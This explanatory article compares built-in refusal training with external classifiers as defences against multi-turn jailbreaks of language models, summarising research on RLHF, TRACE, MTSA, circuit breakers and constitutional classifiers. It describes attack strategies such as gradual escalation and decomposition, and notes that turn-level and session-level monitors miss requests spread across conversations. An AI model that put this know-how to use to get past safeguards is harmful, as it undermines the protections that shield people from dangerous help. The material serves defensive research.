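# Built-in resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks compared with external safeguards

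## Multi-turn jailbreaks and the two kinds of defence

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help someone do serious harm. The companies that release these models therefore train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to give help its provider meant it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, defines it in nearly the same way, as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The attacker can do this through the same text box as every other user, without breaking into any computer.

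The first kind of defence is the model's built-in resistance, which is how often it withholds forbidden help under attack with no other system around it. Some of this resistance comes from refusal training, which is any training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The second kind is an external safeguard, a separate system that inspects what users send, what the model writes back, or the whole conversation, and can block it. Researchers often call these systems guardrails. A company can change either the model or the guardrail without changing the other, so it can choose where to put its effort.

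### One message or many

A multi-turn attack runs over several turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply, and the attacker can change course after each reply. A single-turn attack uses only one message. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 multi-turn methods in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security). For an attack within one dialogue, they require at least two queries and two replies, which excludes a single message with an invented dialogue pasted into it.

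Their formal model is a loop. At each turn *t*, the attacker writes a query based on the goal and the conversation so far, and the model replies based on the conversation, including the new query. A judge, either a person or another language model, then gives the reply a score *s<sub>t</sub>* for how well it meets the attacker's goal. The attack succeeds if *s<sub>t</sub>* reaches a fixed threshold at any turn up to the limit *N*, so the defence has to hold at every turn. Unlike in a single-message attack, the model's earlier replies also become part of the input to its next one.

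Most multi-turn attacks use a few basic strategies, and many combine them. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless topic and moves toward the forbidden request in small steps. In decomposition, the attacker splits the request into parts that each look innocent and combines the answers afterwards. In persona adoption, the attacker sets up a role or a fiction in which the forbidden content seems to belong. In refusal reframing, the attacker responds to a refusal by rephrasing the request. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the networking company Cisco, used these four strategies and a fifth, in which the attacker is deliberately vague about what they want.

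With several of these strategies, no single message need reveal the attacker's purpose, so a safeguard's effectiveness depends heavily on how much of the exchange it covers. Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes. A turn-level monitor checks the current message or reply, a session-level monitor checks the full conversation, and a cross-session monitor can link several conversations. If an attacker spreads the parts of a request over separate chats, turn-level and session-level monitors have only fragments to check.

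### The path of a message through a deployed system

Suppose a customer types a message to a travel company's chat assistant, which the company built on a model it rents from an AI company. The AI company is the provider. It trains the model and, in this case, also hosts it. The travel company is the deployer, which builds a product on the model.

An input check may screen the message first. This is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, and it can stop the message before the model receives it. The provider can run one on all traffic to its servers, and the deployer can put another in front of that. Such a check does not necessarily take the earlier conversation into account. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested NeMo Guardrails, a widely available toolkit, in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. By default it assessed each message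 alone, and they had to configure it to include earlier messages.

The model comes next, and its built-in resistance is mainly the provider's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, lists the usual training methods: imitation of example refusals, and reinforcement learning in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers. The deployer also has some influence, through the model's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sometimes through further training. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo refusal training. While the model is working, a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, can look for signs of trouble. Running a probe requires access to those activations, which only the provider has when the model is rented.

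An output check then screens the reply. It can run while the model is writing and cut the text off partway. Some output checks are exchange classifiers, which assess the reply together with the input that led to it. The provider, the deployer or both may also run this check. If it blocks the reply, the customer typically sees a stock refusal.

The last stage, account-level review, can come hours or weeks later. Whoever keeps the logs can look for patterns across a user's conversations, pass suspicious cases to human reviewers, and restrict or ban the account. The travel company knows its customers individually, whereas the AI company may see only a stream of requests from one business client. OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also trained the model so that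 its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as high-risk. This combines the two kinds of defence, because an outside judgement about the account changes how the model itself behaves.

All this assumes that the provider hosts the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so control at almost every point shifts from the provider to whoever runs the model.

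| Point on the path | Hosted by the provider | Open-weight, run by a deployer | Open-weight, run by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Provider, deployer or both | Deployer | Nobody |
| The model's refusals | Provider, with some influence for the deployer | Provider until release, then the deployer | Provider until release, then the attacker |
| Output check | Provider, deployer or both | Deployer | Nobody |
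| Account-level review | Whoever holds the accounts and logs | Deployer | Nobody |

Some providers expect deployers to add their own safeguards. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3, which Chang and colleagues quote, puts developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". If a deployer adds none, the model's refusals are the only defence.

When both defences are present, an attack has to get past both. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, write this as a joint condition. Let *R* be the model's response, *G* the harmful goal, and *X* whatever the guardrail inspects, whether input or output. The jailbreak succeeds only if

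Assess(guardrail, *X*) = allow  **and**  Judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

When the guardrail blocks a harmful answer, the model has failed but the system as a whole has not. The system also succeeds when the guardrail misses a jailbreak message but the model gives a harmless answer.

### Counting successes and errors

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that, according to the judge, obtained the forbidden help. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Chang and colleagues scored whole conversations of roughly five to ten turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco study, counted 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. If one of five attacks in a conversation works, the ASR is 20% when scored by attack and 100% when scored by conversation.

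OpenAI instead gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts a success for the model only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Two accurate reports could therefore give the same model failure rates of 5% and 40%.

Published multi-turn rates differ in more than their unit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, avoids comparing them directly because the studies use different forbidden behaviours, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that a multi-turn test report at least the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation restarts between trials, whether the attacker can see hidden policy signals, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. Few headline figures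 include all these details, so comparisons within one study are usually more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Two common measures of a detector are its recall and its false positive rate. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags, so flagging 45 out of 50 gives a recall of 90%. A false positive is a harmless request or conversation that a safeguard flags or blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic flagged or blocked in this way, so 8 out of 1,000 is 0.8%. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. At these rates, the detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 8,000 harmless conversations, nearly 90 for every attack it catches. A safeguard for mass use therefore needs a very low false positive rate before people will tolerate automatic blocking.

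A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. It might extract answers to eight out of ten forbidden chemistry questions, where an ordinary jailbreak might extract one. This matters because a person with a dangerous project has many questions and would otherwise need to find a new jailbreak for each. NIST treats transferability as a separate property, meaning that an attack also works on models other than the one on which the attacker developed it.

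Any defender can lower ASR by refusing more, but this makes the model less useful. For example, 5 of 100 attacks might succeed against model A, which wrongly refuses 2 of 100 harmless questions, while only 1 attack succeeds against model B, which refuses 30 harmless questions. B has the lower ASR, but hardly anyone would want to use it. The Frontier Model Forum describes how, in practice, developers patch one weakness after another until the model becomes so cautious that it declines ordinary medical questions. External safeguards involve the same trade-off. Many classifiers produce a probability of harm, and someone has to choose the cut-off, knowing that a lower one raises both recall and false positives.

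So an ASR should be read alongside a measure of wrongful refusals, and that measure should use harmless questions that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. Gibbs and colleagues included 1,200 prompts with alarming words but innocent meanings, such as a request for ways to prevent domestic abuse, and found it difficult to tune guardrails to stop attacks without also blocking these prompts. Their study also showed that a model can get a low ASR because it fails to understand the attacks, which is different from resisting them. The older GPT-3.5 understood only 16.7% of the multi-turn questions, against 87.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

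### From prompts to conversations

The first jailbreaks and the first tests for them used single prompts. HarmBench, perhaps the most widely used standard test, originally ran 510 harmful behaviours against 33 models, each as one message with one reply. Conley and Chang point out that AILuminate, a benchmark of more than 43,000 prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, is also single-turn. Researchers turned their attention to conversations in 2024. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presented Crescendo, a gradual-escalation attack that succeeded against the leading chatbots of the time, and observed that all existing jailbreak benchmarks were single-turn. A few months later, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks through a large exercise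 in human red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system's defences in order to measure them. In the same year, Gibbs and colleagues gave models the same content both in a single message and spread over several. The average success rates were similar, at 21.0% and 24.1% respectively, but the two formats often succeeded on different prompts. For Claude 3 Opus, half of the successful attacks worked in only one format, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed many of the failures.

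Providers now run multi-turn tests themselves, but many of the published figures are for the model alone. Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. OpenAI switches off its production safeguards for its jailbreak tests, describes the result as a measure of one layer of defence, and adds that classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain from the deployed system. A model's ASR may therefore greatly overstate the danger for a customer of a well-guarded hosted service, but may be close to the actual danger for a company that downloads an open-weight model and adds no safeguards. It is still disputed which of the two defences contributes more against multi-turn attacks, and whether the provider, the deployer or nobody controls that defence.

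## The case for training resistance into the model

A language model replies on the basis of the whole conversation, so any sign of where the conversation is heading is already in its input. Many external safeguards receive less context. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-Judge*, a paper on defending against multi-turn attacks, that early guard models such as Llama Guard classify each query and each response separately, without the rest of the dialogue. Newer filters can take in the whole dialogue, but then the operator pays to run a second system on text the model has already processed.

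The model also tends to understand more than an external filter does. A filter runs on all traffic, so it has to use little compute and is usually much smaller than the model it guards. A small filter may miss the meaning of an obscure or encoded message that the model decodes easily. An attack can work only if the model understands what the message asks for, because it can't give useful help with a request it hasn't understood. This argument is weaker against decomposition, because the model can answer each part well without understanding what the parts are for.

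Training changes the model's parameters, so the protection comes with the model. The travel company in the last section gets it without configuring anything, as does a person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, where there is no other defence. However, the protection lasts only until someone alters the model. One of the training methods below uses a publicly released copy of the model with its refusals removed.

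Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that it would be better to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output than to rely on input filters, which only reduce its exposure to attacks. They also say that input and output filters are cumbersome and resource-intensive, and often remain vulnerable to attack.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) credits modern alignment training with much of the decline in single-turn jailbreaks. Its own method is an external detector, so it has no reason to overstate the benefits of training. It adds that defences built for single-turn attacks still handle multi-turn attacks poorly. The case for training therefore depends on whether it can reduce multi-turn jailbreaks as it has reduced single-turn ones.

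### Refusal training from human preferences

The standard way to teach refusals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, set out step by step. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on example requests with good answers. This gives a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*, and the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer people preferred and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that preference is

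P(*y<sub>w</sub>* preferred to *y<sub>l</sub>*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*) ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the last stage the developer adjusts the model π<sub>θ</sub> to maximise

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) ].

E is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far those answers have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets the penalty for drifting. If people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer in the comparisons, the reward model learns to score refusals higher on similar prompts, and the last stage makes refusals more common.

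A single score mixes helpfulness with safety, so an earlier method called Safe-RLHF added a second network, the cost model, which scores harm. Training then maximises reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Pandit and colleagues argue that this cost model misjudges safe answers because it trains on comparisons between answers as well as on labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so a safe answer can get an unsafe score just because it was compared with a safer one. On 1,000 test examples, the Safe-RLHF cost model rated 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, compared with 22 for a cost model trained only on the labels. Training against the Safe-RLHF cost model therefore encourages refusals of harmless questions.

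Their own method, CS-RLHF, uses such a label-trained cost model and maximises

J<sub>R</sub> − λ max(J<sub>C</sub>, 0),

where J<sub>R</sub> is the average reward, J<sub>C</sub> is the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit, and λ is a fixed penalty. "Certifiable" refers to a proof that, with λ large enough, the best solution exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen small amount. The guarantee covers average harm, as the cost model scores it, over the training distribution of prompts. An attacker picks prompts precisely because they are not average.

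On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 single jailbreak prompts, human evaluators counted 86 failures for Safe-RLHF and 17 for CS-RLHF, a large difference on a reasonable sample. For multi-turn attacks, Pandit and colleagues tested five dialogues, and CS-RLHF failed in two and Safe-RLHF in three. They call this one-dialogue difference "a consistent edge", but a standard 95% confidence interval for two failures in five dialogues extends from about 5% to 85%, so the test can't show that either model is better in conversation. If anything, the large single-prompt advantage seems to have mostly disappeared, though five dialogues are too few to show that either.

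### Reasoning over a written policy

Preference training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model prompts sorted by type of harm, with the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters the answers. OpenAI removes the policy from the system prompts and fine-tunes the model on the answers that pass, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The same reward model then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

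Producing the data takes little human work compared with RLHF, because nobody has to write or label answers by hand. In use, the model needs extra compute to generate its reasoning about the policy before it replies.

OpenAI's main example shows why training resistance into the model might help. A user sends an encoded request and tells the model to answer without revealing the decoded text. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, identifies the encoding as a trick, checks the policy and refuses. A filter that could not decode the message would have had no harmful text to detect. The same kind of reasoning could, in principle, deal with gradual escalation, since the model can use it to work out what a series of requests would achieve together.

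OpenAI's evidence for this comes from single prompts. Its o1 model resisted more of the jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT test while refusing fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. Improving on both at once is impressive, because most methods improve one by worsening the other. But OpenAI compared o1 as a whole with GPT-4o and competitors' models, so the results do not separate the effect of the policy training from the effect of o1 being a more capable model.

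### Training on conversations

If refusals learned from single prompts do not carry over, an obvious remedy is to train on dialogues. A common tool for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the reward model and trains straight from pairs of replies. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *h*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *h*)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>l</sub>* | *h*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>l</sub>* | *h*)] ).

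Here *h* is the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. In safety training, *y<sub>w</sub>* is a safe reply and *y<sub>l</sub>* is a harmful one. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *h*) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply *y* after *h*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *h*) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The number β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy, and σ is the function from the RLHF formula.

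At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the safe reply and halves that of the harmful one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β = 0.1. In single-turn training, *h* is one message, while in multi-turn training it is a dialogue, and the developer has to decide which turns to train on.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, argue against training only on the last turn, which is simpler but leaves the model unprepared for the earlier turns where an attack takes shape. Their method sets an attacker model, built from the small open-weight model Zephyr-7B, against the target model they want to protect. In each of three training rounds, the two models hold conversations of up to five turns about 600 sampled harmful goals, and the researchers mix in 1,000 harmless prompts to keep the target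 useful. When the target gives a harmful reply, they obtain a safer alternative and continue the conversation to its end from both versions. A reward model then scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness.

The attacker trains on the DPO loss. For the target, Guo and colleagues use a different one:

L = ( (1/η) [ log (π<sub>new</sub>(*r* | *s*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*r* | *s*)) − log (π<sub>new</sub>(*r*′ | *s*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*r*′ | *s*)) ] − [ R(end) − R(end′) ] )².

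*r* and *r*′ are the two replies at some turn, *s* is the conversation up to that point, and π<sub>old</sub> and π<sub>new</sub> are the target before and after the update. R(end) and R(end′) are the scores of the finished conversations that followed each reply, and η controls how far the model may move in one update. The first square bracket is how much the update favours *r* over *r*′. The second is how much higher the conversation scored after *r* than after *r*′. The loss is zero when the first, divided by η, equals the second. Training therefore scores each reply by how the conversation ends. An early answer that looks innocent but leads to a harmful one will score badly, as a defence against gradual escalation requires.

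In tests by Guo and colleagues, their method cut the fully trained attacker's success rate from 74.5% to 23.5% against Zephyr-7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% against Llama-2-7B. MART, a similar method that uses only single-turn dialogues, left it at 48.5% on Zephyr-7B, which suggests that training on conversations helps. The results on unfamiliar attacks matter more, because the target had practised against earlier versions of this attacker. On Zephyr-7B, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%. These are large drops, but they come from a small, old model, and the attacker used in training learned from hand-made templates that can't cover every strategy. That attacker also became less effective when conversations ran past five turns, so the training gives the target little practice with longer attacks.

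Two outside papers offer some support. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which is mainly about attacks, also assigns credit turn by turn and shows that the results can be used to create preference data for defence. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, tested MTSA and another training method, MUSE, on Llama-3.1-8B against many-shot attacks, which pack dozens of example exchanges into the model's input. Averaged over eight combinations of attack and benchmark, the attack success rate was 76.7% without a defence, 33.3% with MTSA and 30.3% with MUSE. The training therefore also helped against attacks that differ from a real back-and-forth, although about a third of attempts still succeeded.

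### Getting multi-turn resistance from single prompts

Dialogues are expensive to produce, and a model trained on them may learn only the strategies they contain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in October, try to get resistance in conversation from single prompts alone. They begin by proving that this can't work without further assumptions. Two models can have exactly the same preference loss on a fixed set of prompts while one is unsafe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. They then work out what assumptions would be enough, and arrive at this bound:

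R<sub>T</sub> ≤ [ 1 − ρ(1 − e<sup>2ε−Δ</sup>) ] B + L.

R<sub>T</sub> is the expected number of unsafe replies in *T* turns. B, the risk budget, is the sum of the probabilities the original model would assign to unsafe words at each risky point in the trained model's conversations. ρ is the share of B from points where some training example has the same harmful aim. Δ is how strongly training suppressed unsafe words in those examples. ε is how differently the model treats the same aim in a conversation and in a single prompt. L is any risk that training added elsewhere.

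With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2 and L = 0, the bound is about 38% of B if ε is 0.25. If ε is 1, the bound equals B and the training guarantees nothing. Single-prompt training therefore carries over only to the extent that the model treats a harmful aim spread over ten messages much as it treats the same aim in one. Even a bound below B does not prove that the new model is safer than the original was in its own conversations, because B describes the original model on the new model's conversations.

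TRACE trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. In the safe answers, it gives more weight to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that lead into a refusal, which it finds by comparing the model with the copy that has its refusals stripped out. In "I cannot help", the two models may differ most at "cannot", but TRACE shifts some of the weight back to "I" because the refusal begins there. In the harmful answers, it selects the few positions where the probability of a harmful continuation has risen most since the start of training, then lowers the probability of both the harmful token and its most likely substitutes. A further term in the training objective discourages large changes to the model, so TRACE does not need a separate set of harmless examples.

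Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, against seven multi-turn attacks, and counted an attack as successful if any turn produced a harmful reply. TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Its average was 28.98%, against 51.88% for the best competing method on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training with DPO on the same 400 examples lowered the average only from 59.9% to 58.9%, and five of the seven competing methods left the model easier to attack than before.

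TRACE also takes little compute, about three hours on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B. But nearly three in ten attacks still worked, and the hardest of the seven to resist, X-Teaming, succeeded 54% of the time on average and 77% on one model. TRACE and the competing methods all trained on single prompts, so the experiment does not show whether TRACE beats methods that train on dialogues, such as MTSA. The data also appear to contain an error. The seven multi-turn rates listed for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. This makes the before-and-after comparison for that Qwen model unreliable, but it does not affect the comparison between training methods.

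### Circuit breakers

The methods so far train the model to choose a different reply. Zou and colleagues' method, called circuit breakers, tries to make the harmful reply impossible to finish. As a model writes, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Harmful text produces characteristic directions. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that when it starts on harmful content, its representations shift to directions that are useless for continuing it, and the answer turns into nonsense or a refusal.

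This takes two sets of data. The circuit breaker set holds text that produces harmful representations. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues delete the harmful requests from this set and keep only the harmful answers, since otherwise the model would refuse before it reached the representations they want to change. The retain set holds text that the model should go on handling as before: ordinary conversations, the XSTest prompts and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals. Each set has its own term in the loss:

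L<sub>s</sub> = max( 0, cos( rep<sub>orig</sub>(*x<sub>s</sub>*), rep<sub>cb</sub>(*x<sub>s</sub>*) ) )

L<sub>r</sub> = ‖ rep<sub>orig</sub>(*x<sub>r</sub>*) − rep<sub>cb</sub>(*x<sub>r</sub>*) ‖

L = *c<sub>s</sub>* L<sub>s</sub> + *c<sub>r</sub>* L<sub>r</sub>

In these formulas, *x<sub>s</sub>* is a text from the circuit breaker set and *x<sub>r</sub>* is one from the retain set. rep<sub>orig</sub> is the representation in the original model, and rep<sub>cb</sub> is the one in the model with circuit breakers. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing L<sub>s</sub> therefore turns the new representation of harmful text away from its original direction. Once the two are at right angles, the maximum with 0 keeps the loss at 0, so training on L<sub>s</sub> turns them no further. L<sub>r</sub> is the distance between the old and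 new representations of harmless text, so reducing it keeps the new ones close to the old. Training starts with all the weight on L<sub>s</sub> and ends with the weights *c<sub>s</sub>* and *c<sub>r</sub>* equal.

Targeting the representation behind a harmful output is attractive for multi-turn defence because nobody has to list the attacks. Zou and colleagues argue that this representation does not depend on the attack that produced the output, so it should not matter whether the attacker used one message or twenty. Their claim is close to the TRACE bound's assumption that ε is small, and it needs testing in the same way.

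Their results on HarmBench were striking for 2024. Averaged over ten test conditions, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B, while scores for general ability hardly changed. A version of Mistral-7B adversarially trained against a specific attack still had an ASR of 31.7% and lost much more of its conversational ability. However, none of the ten conditions was a multi-turn conversation. The nearest was PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising a single prompt after seeing the replies. Among the attacks that work through the prompt alone, PAIR was the most successful against both protected models, with an ASR of 7.5% on Llama-3-8B and 23.3% on Mistral-7B. This weakly suggests that attackers who adapt succeed more often than those who do not.

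*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-examined claims about the robustness of circuit breakers the same summer. Gong and colleagues found that circuit breakers did better alongside an outside system that rewrites the model's replies.

A newer method also works on the model's internals and does have multi-turn results. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested adjustments to a model's weights or activations made while it runs. Against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and ActorAttack, two versions of the method raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 and 30 percentage points over the undefended model. The better version was more than three times as effective as steering the model along a single "refusal direction". Safety instructions in the system prompt, by far the easiest defence for a deployer to try, did far worse than either version.

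### The price in refused harmless requests

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that safety training can make a model refuse many harmless requests. It fine-tuned two small models on adversarial prompts, without any harmless ones to balance them. On the larger model, the attack success rate on a set of single-prompt jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. The training also made that model refuse most harmless prompts that resembled a jailbreak and about a third of ordinary harmless prompts.

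| Training | Model | Harmless prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts only | 8B | Resembling jailbreaks | 20–22% | 74–84% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 8B | Plain | 4.5% | 32–36% |
| Adversarial prompts only | 3B | Resembling jailbreaks | 14–22% | 90–94% |
| TRACE, default setting | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 5.48% | 17.23% |
| TRACE, milder setting | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 5.48% | 12.15% |

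TRACE adds far fewer refusals, but it still triples them on XSTest. The default setting refuses about 43 of the test's 250 harmless prompts, compared with about 14 for the original model. The milder setting refuses fewer of them but raises the average multi-turn ASR from 27.1% to 31.3%, which seems a good trade-off for most products.

MTSA's effect on over-refusal is unclear. One table in the paper shows the XSTest score for wrongful refusals on Zephyr-7B improving from 0.283 to 0.231, while the text reports a 5.62% increase in the over-refusal rate. The retain set for circuit breakers included XSTest, so a good XSTest score after training would be weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless questions.

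In CS-RLHF, the penalty λ sets the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. When Pandit and colleagues fixed it at 30, every answer in their test was in the safe region, including the answers to jailbreak prompts, but many became much less helpful. They settled on 20. Whoever trains the model makes that choice for everyone who uses it. As Gong and colleagues note, defences of this kind usually require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can neither add nor loosen them.

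## The case for external safeguards

A classifier that runs outside the model only has to decide whether text is harmful. A provider can make it stricter without changing how the model answers the requests that get through. Safety training can also change how the model answers requests it doesn't refuse, and with both CS-RLHF and TRACE, extra safety came with some loss of helpfulness.

A classifier is also quicker to fix than the model itself. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, lists three drawbacks of building robustness into the model: side effects on its performance, less flexibility when someone finds a weakness, and more complexity in an already complex training process. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), training a new classifier takes 30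 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes another hour or two. Deploying it can add days, and the company expects that it can often fix a weakness this way within 1 to 10 days.

To test such repairs, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the older half, and the company trained a classifier on those. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that a patch also stops later attacks, although the writers of the newer prompts were not trying to beat the retrained classifier. The patch also raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

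The operator can also choose the false positive rate in advance by setting the classifier's cut-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many pairs of cut-offs for their input and output checks and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. One limit was that adding the checks could raise the rate of wrong refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With refusal training, the developer finds out how many harmless requests the model refuses only after training, and has to train the model again to change that number.

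Separate safeguards let one model serve different users under different rules. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers after manually checking who they are and how they protect their systems. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* describes two Anthropic models from June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as identical except for the limits on Fable, the version for general use.

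Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, arguing that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the robustness of its classifiers. They base this on Sharma and colleagues' finding that adding classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than refusal training did. If the claim is right, a provider worried about jailbreaks should improve its classifiers first.

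### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after their constitution, a list of plain-language rules defining forbidden and permitted content. In the rules on chemical weapons, forbidden categories include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while permitted ones include common medicines and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals, because without it a classifier has few examples of harmless text that resembles harmful text.

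To turn the rules into training data, the researchers have a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, write requests in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating, paraphrasing and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent new attacks, including multi-turn ones. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples and a pool of ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the rules and generates the data again. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

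The first design had separate input and output classifiers. Because the output classifier ran while the model was still writing, it had to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the whole of it would be harmful. Its training loss is

L = λ L<sub>NTP</sub>(*t*<sub>1:*T*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*T*′=1…*T*</sub> L<sub>BCE</sub>( *y*, p(*y* = 1 | *t*<sub>1:*T*′</sub>) ).

Here *t*<sub>1:*T*</sub> is a reply of *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. L<sub>BCE</sub> is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. If the reply is harmful, a prediction of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. The sum adds this loss over all tokens. L<sub>NTP</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include to stabilise the training, and λ sets its weight. During training,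 they gradually replace the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the cut-off ends the reply.

Their first red-teaming exercise tested a prototype that favoured security over everything else. Of 405 invited participants, about 183 were active. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a single jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too impractical to sell as a product.

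Participants did get some answers, but Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that partial leaks matter less than they seem to. Suppose a weapons project has 50 steps, and a person completes a step 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. The most successful participant's results suggest full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, for an average success rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.0002%, compared with 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.7%, with an unguarded model. The size of that gap depends on the assumption that the person gets only one try at each step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can ask follow-up questions and repeat failed steps would do much better.

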